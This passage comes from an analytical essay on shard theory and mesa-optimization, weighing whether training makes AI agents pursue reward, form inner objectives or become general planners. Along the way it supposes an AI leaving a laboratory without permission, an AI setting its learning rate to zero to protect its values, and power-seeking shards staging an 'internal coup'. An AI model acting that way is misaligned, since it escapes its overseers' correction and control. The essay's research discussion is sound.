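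The argument also depends on the training method. Turner later added a note limiting his essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. He had already discussed an exception, value iteration, which keeps a table of how good each state is and repeatedly passes value back from each state to its neighbours. If cocaine on the other side of the world would bring an enormous reward, that value eventually reaches the agent's present location, and the agent goes to get it. Turner thinks such results have little to do with real agents, which can't try everything. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern, who argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The clearest case is a program that learns to predict reward and, before each move, searches for the actions with the highest predicted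 total. The training signal, or at least a learned copy of it, then becomes the criterion of an inner search. Even a policy-gradient agent might come to pursue something close to reward, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes several forms this could take.

Separating reward from the agent's goal does not lead straight to shards either. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx starts from a similar separation in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026). Reward is supposed to be both a simple inborn signal that drives learning and what an agent is ultimately trying to get, but nothing in people seems to be both. Identifying reward with the satisfaction of acquired goals leads to another small regress, because acquiring a goal looks like a kind of learning, and learning needs a target, which the goals were supposed to provide.

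The chisel view avoids this regress because learning needs only a rule for making changes. De Font-Reaulx avoids it by treating reward signals as evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", much as signals from the retina are evidence about distance. The mind estimates basic value and tries to maximize it. Such an agent doesn't pursue its reward signal, but it does have a single target throughout its life.

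### Influences in place of an objective

Turner uses "values" to mean shards, which influence decisions in certain contexts, whereas a mesa-objective ranks the options in a search. These seem to be different kinds of thing. If training produces only shards, there is no mesa-objective to identify.

We can write the contrast down. A searcher with an objective O picks the option x with the highest O(x), whatever the context. An agent made of shards picks the option with the most support in context s:

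$$\text{support}(x, s) = \sum_i g_i(s)\, b_i(x)$$

Here g is how strongly the context activates shard i, and b is how much that shard favours the option. This formula is only one simple possibility. For example, an office robot might have one shard for tidying and another for recharging, each of which favours its own activity by 1. In a littered room the activations are 2 for tidying and 1 for recharging, so the robot tidies. In a corridor with a socket they are 0.5 and 1, so it recharges. No fixed ranking of tidying and recharging gives both results.

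A ranking does exist, however, if we describe the options more finely. "Tidying in a littered room" can rank above "recharging in a littered room", with the order reversed for the corridor. Some theorems show that an agent whose choices avoid certain kinds of inconsistency must act as if it were maximizing expected utility. Turner points out that these theorems don't determine what the utility depends on, which could be how often the agent has to look at a cube in a blue room. He is 80 per cent confident that it's very hard to train an agent whose values would settle, on reflection, into a utility function over nothing but diamonds or happy people.

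So an objective might be able to describe a set of shards, but it may be no shorter than a list of what the agent does in each context. In that case, we couldn't use it to predict what the agent would do in a context that isn't on the list.

A more serious difficulty is that the formula above is itself a scoring rule. If a network generated many plans, added up the bids for each and carried out the plan with the highest total, it would be searching by an explicit criterion and would arguably count as a mesa-optimizer under the 2019 definition. It wouldn't count if the shards merely pushed it towards one action or another as contexts changed. The argument depends on how shards combine and how many plans they compare, and the theory doesn't specify either.

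Turner would presumably see a category mistake here, which the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) describes as treating something as belonging to one kind when it belongs to another. In Ryle's example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and offices, and then asks where the University is. The University is the way everything the visitor has seen is organized, not a further building. Someone who has a full account of an agent's shards and still asks where its objective is may be making the same mistake. But the comparison helps Turner less than it might, because the University does exist and can pursue a policy that no single college holds. An agent might likewise have a steady direction that isn't located in any one of its parts.

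This argument bears on attribution more directly than the others do, and it also changes what we would need to be assured of. Christiano's second step asks for an agent that optimizes only for the intended objective, and Turner sees no reason to demand this. He expects that an AI that strongly valued both protecting people and making paperclips would do some of each, so its designers wouldn't have to get every value right. But he also thinks a value does people no good below some threshold of strength. For example, someone might decide their aversion to spiders is silly and get rid of it through exposure therapy. An inspector would therefore have to confirm that the good influences are present, that they are strong enough, and that the agent won't remove them, which could easily be more work than confirming that its only objective is the intended one.

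### Human values as inner alignment failures

Turner's main evidence that a good agent doesn't need an objective matching its training signal comes from people. He argues that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade is acting on patterns of thought that earlier rewards built up, not choosing the most reliable way to activate his reward circuitry. Turner contrasts the soldier with a woman in a 1986 case report. Doctors had placed an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain, and she could control the current herself. She found the stimulation erotic and spent whole days on it, neglecting her family and her hygiene, until she had an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. Turner thinks this is what happens when someone optimizes human reward circuitry fairly competently.

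He concludes that patriotism, altruism and love of one's family are inner alignment failures with respect to the brain's reward circuitry. This claim is about learning within one brain, however that brain came to exist, unlike the familiar comparison with evolution. Turner argues that human-compatible values have never arisen in any other way, so a project to eliminate inner alignment failures rules out the only method known to work. Pope goes further and suggests that the solution might be to "cause a carefully orchestrated inner alignment failure in a simple learning system".

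Turner adds in a footnote that he no longer thinks in terms of inner alignment failures and uses the phrase only to communicate. The phrase does not fit his view because an inner alignment failure is a mismatch between two objectives, and he denies both that reward expresses an objective and that a person's values amount to one. In his own terms, the claim is that reward circuitry has produced people who care about things other than reward. One researcher with a similar picture of the mind told Pope that "failure" was the wrong word, because evolution could convey only a little information to the learning brain and this was a workable way to do it.

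The soldier is also a less clear case than he seems, because the thought of saving his friends might have become rewarding to him by association. Turner acknowledges in another footnote that reward spreads to whatever people associate with rewarding things. He played a video game about a goose with his girlfriend, and he infers that merely thinking about geese is now rewarding for him.

Human values have only ever come from human learning, but that would be true however the learning worked. The same process has also produced plenty of cruelty. Turner guesses that the human case provides about one bit of evidence against the outer and inner approach, which should halve the odds, taking someone from 50 per cent to 33 per cent. That seems about right, or even a little high, since brains do a good deal besides reinforcement learning. The human case does show that an agent can be tolerable without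 matching its training signal, so assurance need not mean checking for a match, but it gives little idea of what to check for instead.

### Where does one agent end and another begin?

Counting levels requires a way to tell one agent from another, and Pope doubts that there is a single correct way to do this inside a network. He imagines training a small three-layer network with REINFORCE. We would normally call this network one agent, but we could equally call it three agents that pass messages to one another. Each weight gets the same update under either description, or under any other division of the weights into groups.

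Pope then adds an extreme assumption, in which training rewards manipulating people, solving maths problems and helping people, each layer can handle only one of these tasks, and each reward changes only the layer responsible. The maths layer is never updated for manipulation, so it can't come to value manipulation. The network's behaviour can then be described as a consensus among three agents with different values. Real specialization is much messier, and Pope thinks it produces a continuous range of possible inner agents, in which shards are the dense regions.

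The boundaries can still reflect real differences. A heart is different from a liver, even though natural selection isn't defined in terms of organs. Pope's own example supports this, because once the layers have specialized, dividing the network by layer is informative in a way that separating its odd-numbered weights from its even-numbered ones is not.

One could also look for a test that picks out the real agents. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. During training, every layer of Pope's network seems to pass this test, because gradient descent would change a layer if we changed what its output led to. After training, a layer that carries out a fixed calculation fails, though one that plans might still pass. So the result depends on whether we include the training process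 in the system.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) identifies a related problem in Kenton and colleagues' procedure for finding agents. The procedure uses extra variables for the mechanisms behind events, such as the rule that determines a decision. One can write essentially the same causal model with or without these variables, but the procedure finds an agent only in the version with them. The paper treats this as a flaw to repair, so it defines goal-directedness in ordinary causal models, which don't need the extra variables.

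Abel and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, accept the dependence instead. They argue that a system has agency only relative to prior choices, including where to draw its boundary, and that these choices are arbitrary. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. It proposes identifying agency by how a system processes information, and it reserves the term for the highest of three classes of processing. The dispute is open, but Pope needs only the conclusion that the number of levels inside a network depends partly on how we describe it.

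The conclusion is much weaker outside a single network. When one AI system trains another and saves the result in a separate file, people can delete the first and leave the second running, so there are two systems whatever frame we choose. The argument about boundaries is therefore strongest inside a network, where limited computation already stops the regress.

If there is no definite list of inner agents, an inspector can't check them one at a time. The inspector needs a test whose result doesn't depend on how anyone draws the boundaries between them, such as a test of the whole policy's behaviour. A detector that looks for parts resembling optimizers may not qualify, because two networks can behave identically in every situation when only one of them contains such a part.

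### The evaluator inside the agent

Foster questions whether positing an evaluator helps explain how an agent makes decisions. People often imagine a planning agent as an inner agent that consults an evaluator, a component that scores plans but makes no decisions. Foster asks how the inner agent decides which plans to submit and what to do with the scores. If it contains a still smaller agent with another evaluator, the same question applies to that agent. Eventually some arrangement of parts that aren't agents must do the deciding. Foster suggests that we could have explained the original agent in terms of those parts, and that it's unclear what we gained by adding the evaluator.

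Ryle used a regress of the same form against the "intellectualist legend", his name for the view that people act intelligently by first considering a suitable rule and then following it. On this view, a hero consults a moral maxim before swimming out to a drowning man. But people can consider rules well or badly, and the hero might have thought of a recipe or a rule of logic instead. If every intelligent act needs an earlier intelligent act of reflection, he must first reflect on how best to reflect, and so on without end, so he can never act. Applying the rule also takes good sense, because a rule is general and the situation is particular. A soldier doesn't become a shrewd general just by agreeing with Clausewitz. Ryle says that when he acts intelligently, he is "doing one thing and not two", and concludes that intelligence lies in the way a person acts, not in a prior mental performance.

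Ryle accepts that people often plan before they act. His regress argument shows only that not every intelligent act can result from planning. Foster's likewise shows only that an agent can't make all its decisions by consulting an evaluator, so it may still make some of them that way.

Daniel Dennett kept the inner agents and argued that the regress is harmless because it ends. In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) recalls his answer from 1978. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions first divides the job among homunculi that evaluate, remember and oversee. The programmer then divides each of them into smaller, less clever homunculi, until the smallest need only pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do.

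Dennett requires each inner agent to be simpler than the one that contains it. For example, if each can use at most half as many computing steps as the one containing it, an agent with a billion steps has room for at most about thirty levels. The condition fails in a line of AI successors, where each system may be more capable than its maker. Dennett's answer ends the regress of explanation, but it doesn't help someone who has to trust the hundredth successor.

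The answer also weakens Foster's challenge, because an evaluator can be one of the simple parts. A traditional chess program scores positions without any inner agent, and knowing about its evaluator helps us predict its moves. If we change its score for a bishop, we can predict that it will make different exchanges. We need experiments to find out whether a trained network contains anything similar.

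Some philosophers would still object to this kind of answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, Jerry Fodor, who defended the idea that thinking is computation, admitted that Ryle's arguments apply to nearly all of cognitive psychology. If it was a mistake to answer Ryle's conceptual questions with mechanisms, Fodor wrote, "I am in trouble". He replied to Ryle at length, but the philosopher Julia Tanney argues that his replies fail. The objection matters less for alignment than for philosophy of mind, because an engineer who wants to know what a network will do needs the mechanism, whether or not it explains what intelligence is.

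In 2008 Dennett revised his picture, bringing it closer to shard theory. He still thought the old answer basically right, but he regretted having compared the mind to a committee with clear lines of reporting. He now thought that neurons compete for energy, raw materials and influence, and that he had stopped the regress at least one step too early. Gesell and De Brigard (2018) argue that this change creates a problem, because dividing a person's work into smaller and smaller tasks may not produce the same hierarchy as building up from neurons. Shard theorists could have the same problem, since they name shards after what an agent does, such as tidying, and the network's circuits may not divide along those lines.

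Shards also risk becoming homunculi themselves. Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, discusses the argument of the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker that it is a fallacy to credit part of an animal with psychological states that make sense only for the whole animal. Shard theorists write of shards that bid and want. Bidding is harmless, because Pope and Turner explain it without an inner agent. But Pope also describes moral philosophy as a negotiation in which a person's old shards look for situations where a new shard would disagree with them, then restrict it so that they don't lose influence. A shard that can do that has foresight and an interest in its own survival. Unless someone can break the negotiation down into simpler steps, the account explains an agent with other agents, which is what Foster complained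 about.

### Which rewards produce which values?

None of this tells a designer what to do. Turner says nobody knows how to supply rewards so that a network ends up caring about people, and he calls this the bottleneck of technical alignment. One commenter on the essay accepts that robust grading is very hard and that loss functions chisel circuits into networks, but can't see why this is good news. The commenter argues that if rewards don't determine an AI's goals, designers have even less control than they thought, and the likely result is a bizarre policy whose values are hard to infer from the training recipe.

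Turner discusses the proposal to reward an AI whenever it makes its trainer smile. Anyone who thinks the AI will adopt the reward as its goal will consider the proposal hopeless. On the chisel view, it fails only if no likely series of such rewards would build shards that care about people, and Turner doesn't find it obvious that none would. He grants that not knowing how a scheme would fail doesn't make it safe.

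Another of his examples shows how easily a sensible reward could do harm. Suppose an AI already cares about people, and its trainers invent situations that might tempt it to leave the laboratory without permission. In one, the AI believes that someone outside is dying and there is no time to ask. It leaves, and the trainers penalize it. The penalty weakens the computations that led it to go and help, so the AI now cares a little less about people.

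Turner's approach does offer a less demanding standard. Daniel Ziegler, another alignment researcher, wants guarantees that people can grade every training situation the AI can understand, and that the AI will never make a catastrophic decision in any situation it could meet after training. Turner thinks both are excessive. Probably no human would behave acceptably in every possible situation, and even Gandhi would go on a killing spree in some. An AI with good values would avoid situations that it expected to corrupt it. Rewards in the early and middle parts of training matter most, because a sufficiently capable AI could set its own learning rate to zero, and later rewards would then have no effect. The AI's values therefore have to be right before it is able to protect them, since it could protect bad values too.

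The old question was whether training gives an agent the objective that the rewards were meant to express. Turner asks whether it gives the agent values that fall within some larger set of acceptable ones. His condition should be easier to meet, but checking either one requires us to know what values training produces. Under shard theory, those depend on the order of the agent's experiences and on how it represents them, as well as on the reward function. Turner doubts that a precise theory of how training produces values will arrive in time. He hoped for useful partial results, and said that he would become more pessimistic if the chisel view hadn't led to any verified findings within about a year.

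The same question comes up whenever one system trains another. An AI with excellent values that builds a successor has to predict which values the rewards it gives will produce, and it can get this wrong even if neither system has anything we could call an objective.

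## Do shards turn into agents with objectives of their own?

Late in 2022 Turner wrote a story about using fairly ordinary reinforcement learning to train an AI to make large numbers of diamonds. At first the AI has simple rules, such as approaching a diamond when one is near. By the end it has a few major shards, including one for diamonds and one for gaining power, which plan, guard against each other and make a deal. If these shards really plan for goals, then someone inspecting the network might find several objectives at the end of training, even if they couldn't find a single one early on.

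### The missing middle

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, raised this problem in a comment on the story. He thought shard theory improved on two older pictures of an agent, as a bag of rules of thumb and as a rational maximizer. But researchers had long expected an advanced AI to start out as the first and end up as the second, without knowing what happened in between. In Kokotajlo's reading, shards start as simple rules and end up with beliefs and desires, and shard theory doesn't explain that change either. He asked whether the theory had just reproduced the original problem inside the agent's head.

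The story gives him some support. Gaining power helps with many of the AI's training tasks, so its power-seeking shard keeps growing, and the AI acquires an alignment problem of its own. Further training could make it care less about diamonds. A new setting could activate the power-seeking shard more strongly than training did. Some shards might push for a sudden change to the whole balance among them, which Turner calls an "internal coup". He expects the AI to cope with these problems better than people would, because it can read its own weights, keep backups and test changes on a copy of itself.

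Turner replied that the hole was somewhat smaller than Kokotajlo said, but still substantial. He pointed to the baby in the juice example, whose planning begins with rules like "if the world model predicts that this movement will bring a pouch into view, make it". The diamond story contains a more advanced rule. When a nearby person is in a certain mood, the AI starts a four-step-deep search for actions that will please people, and stops after fifteen time steps. This is still an if-then rule, but it triggers a small search with a criterion.

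Such examples make the middle ground easier to imagine, but they don't explain when training would produce rules of this kind, or what would combine them into something with a lasting goal. Turner said he didn't think mature shards were quite rational agents, though he was confused about the ways in which they were agentic. He later wrote that he had burned out before getting past the introductory material. He had turned to experiments instead, partly because he hadn't yet confirmed that real systems develop several situational shards.

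### From heuristics to subagents

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, wrote more harshly that shard theory is hardly even a hypothesis. He said it mostly restates what many machine-learning researchers already assume, that a network is a set of heuristics. Turner replied that people who assume this usually picture a collection of shallow statistical rules, whereas shard theory describes heuristics that interlock and gradually build up intelligence.

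Ngo would like the theory to say more about how agents form from shards. In his version, heuristics combine into subagents and these combine into larger ones, becoming more goal-directed at each level. He traces the idea to Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986), which explains intelligence as the joint work of many simple parts. Ngo works in the opposite direction from Dennett, who broke the mind down into ever simpler homunculi, and asks at what level the combined parts start to pursue consequences. He thinks shard theorists have been so focused on rebutting the picture of the rational maximizer that they have ignored how rational agents might emerge from shards.

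Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) proposes one way this could happen. An agent systematizes its values when it learns to represent them as special cases of simpler and broader ones, as physicists came to see Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity. His clearest human example is the utilitarian, who starts with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and comes to care mainly about maximizing welfare. Someone who once valued honesty for its own sake may then decide it matters only for its results, and start lying whenever that is useful. In shard terms, Ngo says, negotiation can lead to a coalition that leaves some shards with almost no power.

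He expects an advanced AI's early values to be close to whatever strategies earned reward. He also expects its behaviour to be broadly acceptable, since extreme misbehaviour would conflict with many of those values. The danger comes when the values merge. Curiosity, a liking for new tools and a habit of stockpiling resources might become a single desire to gain power over the world. A merger that sounds much better is that obedience and human morality might become a desire to do what people would have wanted under ideal conditions.

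How far this goes depends on a trade-off between simplicity and preserving existing values, which Ngo calls conservatism. Gradient descent tends to find simple solutions, and engineers often reinforce this by penalizing large weights. But it also moves in small steps, so a network's representations of its values should change slowly. Ngo suspects that early advanced AIs will be more conservative than people because large networks have less need to simplify. Simplicity can also make values narrower. If an AI that values resources in general is trained further in settings where money is the only resource, it may end up valuing only money. Both processes can eliminate a value that doesn't fit. If nine of an agent's ten values merge into one, keeping the tenth adds disproportionate complexity, and training may discard it.

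A commenter on *Value systematization* argued that an agent with three values has no reason to replace them with a fourth that summarizes them. The agent might use the summary as a shortcut, but it would keep checking against the originals. Ngo replied that the originals are often poorly defined where they conflict. He gave the example of a person who follows moral rules and thinks it is right to pull a lever that sends a runaway trolley towards one person instead of several, but wrong to push someone in front of it. The same person sees no moral difference between using a lever and using their hands. A simpler value would resolve the conflict. The commenter pointed out that such people do reach decisions, so their values must already combine somehow. Another commenter suggested that an agent could add an exception for each conflict as it comes up, much as a chess expert's rules become more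 detailed and implicit with experience.

An agent that patched its values in this way would remain a good example of shard theory. But patches only cover conflicts that have already come up, so the pressure to systematize should be greatest in new situations. Ngo compares this to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about how to use power only after winning the election. Someone who inspected such an AI at the end of training would correctly identify its old values but learn little about the values it would develop later. Ngo agrees that all this is very speculative. His evidence comes mostly from human moral thinking, and he notes that people rarely feel the urge to systematize their tastes in food.

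### Do shards need their own world models?

Pope and Turner think most shards are like thermostats and have no world models of their own, which gives them a reply to the charge that they fill the head with little agents. One reader asked whether this also holds for a complicated shard that plans far ahead, such as one for earning money on the stock market. Turner guessed that even the most advanced shards couldn't consult a private world model in relative isolation from other shards, but he said he felt fairly ignorant about how advanced shards behave.

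Another reader doubted this, citing a proposal by the neuroscientists Michael Shadlen and Daphna Shohamy about how people make choices. Someone deciding between an apple and a chocolate bar recalls how each has tasted, how they felt afterwards, and perhaps their grandmother's apple pie. These memories sit in physically separate networks, which must take turns influencing the decision. The reader suggested that each memory network is both a miniature world model and at least part of a shard. For example, the memory that licking juice tastes sweet makes a prediction about juice, while the memories behind a habit of saying "thank you" make predictions about receiving things from adults and none about juice.

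Shards can share a world model and still have different objectives, so it matters less than it might seem whether each has its own model. If a shard can use the shared model to predict the results of plans, it has something like an objective once it also has a criterion for judging those results. Without a private model, a shard can't hold beliefs that its rivals lack, which probably makes it harder to hide a plan from them. The thermostat comparison doesn't settle much either, because it describes most shards, and a few exceptions would be enough to bring back the problem of nested objectives.

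### How one shard could gain control

Chan's summary of shard theory includes the thesis that agentic shards will eventually control what the agent does. His example is a health shard that steers a person away from a candy store. Inside the store, the candy shard would be strongly active and might well win. But the health shard can influence the route earlier, while the candy shard is inactive, so the two never compete. Similarly, a shard for getting work done can keep someone away from video games.

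For this to work, the agent must be able to predict what will set off its own shards. Turner thinks it would learn to do so simply by learning to predict what it will observe. He imagines wanting pretzels only when a bag of them is near. If his world model left this out, it would wrongly predict that he will walk past the bag and leave the house without eating.

Avoidance also affects later learning. A candy shard that never steers behavior is never reinforced, while the health shard still is, so Chan expects shards that aren't agentic to lose influence gradually. But under the simple policy-gradient rule, a shard that is never active doesn't weaken, because its weights have a gradient of zero, like the garden weight while the baby was in the kitchen. The old habit would return in full strength if friends one day dragged the person into the store. Chan suggests that the shard is weakened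 instead by regularization, which penalizes a network for weights it doesn't need. If every update removes 0.1 per cent of each weight, for example, an unused weight falls to half its size after about 690 updates.

Chan thinks that if shard theory is correct, agents should become more agentic overall as they grow more coherent, but he is ambivalent about how this would happen. It might look like a power grab, or the shards might merge and reconcile. One supporter of the theory describes large coalitions of shards that keep rival shards from activating or even forming. A sceptic replied that he doubted the parts of a brain use such sophisticated strategies. He thought it more likely that a single goal-directed shard would take over or that many would merge into one.

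Another reader asked whether the thesis makes the rest of the theory obsolete, since a winning agent would leave the shards with nothing to do. He was told that shards would still do the planning, evaluating and acting. That seems right as a description of what the agent is made of, but it doesn't show that the agent would still have many aims.

### Two shards and a softmax

Chan illustrates the thesis with a toy model in which each shard has a single score, z. The agent follows the advice of shard i with probability

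$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

This formula, called a softmax, turns any set of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two shards, only the difference between their scores matters. If the agentic shard leads by d, the agent follows the other shard with probability 1/(1 + eᵈ). That probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, 12 per cent when the agentic shard leads by 2, and 2 per cent when it leads by 4. Chan assumes that the agentic shard's score keeps rising while the other's doesn't, so the probability of following the other shard approaches zero.

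Will the agentic shard's score actually rise? We can apply the policy-gradient rule to the model by treating the choice of which shard to follow as the action. If p is the agentic shard's probability, and the agent earns r₁ on average by following it and r₂ by following the other, the average change in its lead after each decision is

$$2\,\eta\,p\,(1-p)\,(r_1 - r_2)$$

So a shard gains nothing, on average, just from being agentic, but it does gain if following it earns more reward. Suppose following the health shard in the candy store earns 0.5 and following the candy shard earns 1, with equal scores and a learning rate of 1. The health shard's score then falls relative to the candy shard's, at first by an average of 0.25 per decision. The health shard will lose a direct contest, which is why avoidance matters so much to the thesis. Even a shard that earns more is slow to eliminate its rival,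 because p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 1. When the rival's probability is down to 2 per cent, the lead grows about thirteen times more slowly than it did at the start.

The model also assumes that both shards are active whenever the agent makes a decision. Suppose instead that the health shard is inactive at parties, and that the person makes a tenth of their food decisions there. The candy shard then decides everything at parties, whatever the scores are elsewhere. If the health shard leads by 4 in all other contexts, the candy shard's overall share is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 12 per cent. Increasing that lead cannot bring the share below 10 per cent. For the share to fall below that, the health shard would have to become active at parties, or become active when the invitation arrives so that the person stays at home.

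Chan defines an agentic shard as one that behaves strategically in all contexts, so his thesis partly assumes the breadth it depends on. Turner's diamond story explains how a shard might become that broad. His AI learns to walk up to diamonds, win simulated games of chess and solve mazes, and each task ends with the AI near a diamond and receiving a reward. The diamond shard therefore gets some of the credit every time and becomes active in almost every context. An AI whose tasks ended in many different ways would presumably be less likely to develop such a broad shard.

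### Would the winner be a mesa-optimizer?

Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" only for whole networks, so a single shard can't be one. But a network that a shard controls might be, depending on how it does so.

A health shard might be just a habit, which earlier rewards happened to build up, of crossing the road before reaching the candy store. The habit would keep the rival candy shard inactive without comparing any plans. A network run by such habits would have no mesa-objective, however purposeful it looked. It would resemble the plants that Hubinger and colleagues mention, which carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance.

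The mature diamond shard in Turner's story, by contrast, is part of a search with a criterion. The AI considers a rough plan, its world model predicts the consequences, and the diamond shard adjusts the plan so that it leads to more diamonds. If the other shards have little influence, the network fits the 2019 definition, and its mesa-objective is roughly the diamond shard's criterion. Turner observes that such planning is still made of interwoven heuristics, as a rock is made of atoms. This is compatible with the definition, which concerns the algorithm that a network runs, because search algorithms are always made of simpler steps.

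The people-pleasing rule is harder to classify because the network searches by one criterion for fifteen time steps, then stops, and might search by a different one in another context. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure for us to expect a coherent objective. They call this assumption reasonable but admit that it's unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. Search wouldn't be sufficient in a network with many small searches, each tied to its own context. An inspector could find many criteria in such a network but no single objective to compare with the base objective.

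If one planning shard does take over, the agent again has an identifiable objective, but we have less reason than usual to expect it to match the base objective. Training normally favours whatever earns reward, but a shard can also gain control partly by keeping the agent away from situations where rival shards would earn reward, as the health shard does with sugar. Such a shard's criterion might never have been tested in those situations. How far a shard can use avoidance depends on who chooses the agent's experiences. When engineers choose every training task, the agent can avoid only what its own actions would have led to within a task. Turner's AI learns continuously, without resets, so its earlier choices affect what it encounters later, and a shard that steers those choices also influences which of its rivals get reinforced.

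## Does general planning take over from the shards?

In Chan's summary, an agentic shard gains control by outcompeting the other shards. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, expects all the shards to lose control to a general-purpose planner, which would infer what each shard tends to bring about and pursue those aims itself. A capable agent would then contain explicit goals, and the question of attribution would have an answer again. This can only happen if training produces a general planner.

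### Why training might favour inner search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, give two main reasons to expect inner search. One is that search generalizes across varied tasks. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of policies still under consideration. Training can spend all its bits on tuning the network's responses, or it can spend some on building a search into the network, which then supplies further bits for every task it meets. Suppose that there are N tasks, that each needs a completely different policy, and that training has P bits to spend. If it costs f(x) bits to build a search that supplies x bits per task, each task gets a total of

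$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Training has to divide its tuning among all the tasks, but the search can be used in full on each one. For example, suppose P is 1,000 bits, and building a search that adds 10 bits to every task uses 400 of them. With 10 tasks, tuning alone gives each task 100 bits, while building the search gives each only 70 (60 from the remaining tuning and 10 from the search). With 100 tasks, tuning alone gives each 10 bits, and building the search gives each 16. Building the search gives each task more bits once there are more than 40 tasks (400 divided by 10).

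The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the tasks have nothing in common. One reader pointed out that the language model GPT-2 did well on many tasks with a single policy of predicting text. If tuning for one task also helps with others, N is effectively much smaller than the number of tasks.

The other reason is compression, since training tends to favour simple networks and a short search procedure can produce complicated behaviour. Writing out the route through a maze with 2,000 left-or-right turns takes 2,000 bits, and a maze with ten times as many turns takes ten times as many bits, but a program that can solve any maze stays the same length. If training strongly favours short programs, it might produce a general maze-solver even when the network is trained on a single maze.

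Another reader objected that search generalizes well only if the searcher knows what its options are, what each would lead to and how good the results would be. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, Go and shogi, had the exact rules of each game, and its engineers wrote the search themselves. One of the post's authors estimated that the trained network without that search plays at about the level of an International Master, which is very good but not superhuman. In the video games Dota and StarCraft, where the leading systems had no perfect simulator to search with, most of the optimization went into training.

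The same reader suspected that a large enough collection of heuristics could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks. Someone answered with a game in which heuristics seem useless. The player starts with a random string of characters. Each turn, the player adds either A or B to the end, and then a scrambling function called SHA-256 replaces the whole string with its output. After ten turns, the player wins if the first bit of the result is 1. Moving at random wins half the time. A player who can try out five sequences of moves in advance will find a winning one about 97 per cent of the time. Heuristics can't do this, because the function's designers tried to ensure that similar strings give unrelated results. Few real tasks make heuristics this useless, but many have some element that nobody can learn in advance.

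### What search costs

Rohin Shah doubts that training will produce inner search with a distinct goal, because heuristics need far less computation and training strongly favors efficiency. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might well compare ten plans, or even a million, but Shah thinks generating those plans would then be most of the work.

We can use Hubinger and colleagues' measure to estimate how much of the search happens before the planner compares candidates. If only one plan in 10¹⁰⁰ is good enough, finding it takes about 332 bits. Picking the best of a million candidates supplies about 20 bits, so whatever proposed the candidates must supply the other 312, or 94 per cent. On the shard account, the shards would propose the candidates, much as Pope thinks some of people's values affect which plans come to mind.

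Shah's point also weakens the argument from compression. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* criticizes the usual formal measure of simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. This measure ignores how long the program takes to run. Programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's, but a network usually has a fixed amount of computation for each output. Hubinger and colleagues themselves expect a penalty on running time to make mesa-optimizers less likely. They add that gradient descent moves in small steps, so it may never reach a search algorithm that is useless until most of it is in place.

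John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that Shah seemed to have only brute-force search in mind. A program looking for a route through a maze can first ignore the walls, which gives it the straight-line distance to the exit as a rough guide to which corridors to try. This works for any start and finish, so it speeds up the search without tying it to one goal. *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?* makes a similar point about gradient descent, which is a search method because it can work on a very wide range of objectives, even though hardly any of its work consists of trying options and checking the consequences.

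Shah accepted that such methods exist. But if a network only ever has one goal, nothing in training keeps its search general, and gradient descent would fill it with shortcuts specific to that goal. If the network keeps giving its search new subgoals, the search may stay general, but some other part of the network is choosing the subgoals, and Shah asked what the mesa-objective of such a network would be. This helps shard theory, because a network could contain a powerful general planner and still get all its goals from shards.

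Wentworth answered that searches call further searches to solve subproblems, and that engineers could find the outermost search and give it a goal of their choice. He thinks this would work even on an adult human if they could read and edit the brain, since people already take on arbitrary tasks at work. But the result would pursue that goal single-mindedly and be quite unlike a normal person, because most people act out of habit most of the time. Shah didn't expect this to work, because he thinks minds are closely tuned to the domains they learned in and that search plays a more cursory role.

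In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah roughly guessed that if essentially current techniques produce artificial general intelligence within two decades, there is about a 70 per cent chance that it will be a mesa-optimizer. He reasoned that gradient descent is too simple to do sophisticated learning, so the network it trains will have to do some of its own. This guess seems to conflict with his doubts about search, but the two may be compatible, because a network could learn in this way without having a separate, explicit goal.

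### From a habit to an explicit goal

Ruthenis set out the case for a takeover in *Value Formation* (November 2022). The argument starts with an agent made of simple heuristics, each of which recommends an action based on some part of the world. Together they earn at least half of the available reward, but the environment is too complex for fixed heuristics to be enough. So training adds a planner, which takes a description of a desired state and returns the actions that, according to the agent's world model, would bring the world closest to it.

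Ruthenis thinks training is unlikely to make this planner pursue reward directly. The agent may have no concept of whatever earns reward, just as people in the Stone Age had no concept of genes. Even if it does, much of its know-how is in the heuristics, not in the world model. A planner that pursued reward directly would have to do without that know-how, so the agent would perform worse at first. Gradient descent makes only changes that help immediately, so it wouldn't make this one.

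At first, therefore, the heuristics control the planner. They can set its problems, as when pain makes a person think only about how to stop it. They can keep it away from certain plans, as fear does, or override its answer, as when someone staggers back from a sudden threat. But the planner has no access to how the heuristics work, only to how strongly each one pushes and for what. Training could make the heuristics readable to the planner one at a time, but Ruthenis thinks it would be quicker to improve the planner's ability to work out what they do.

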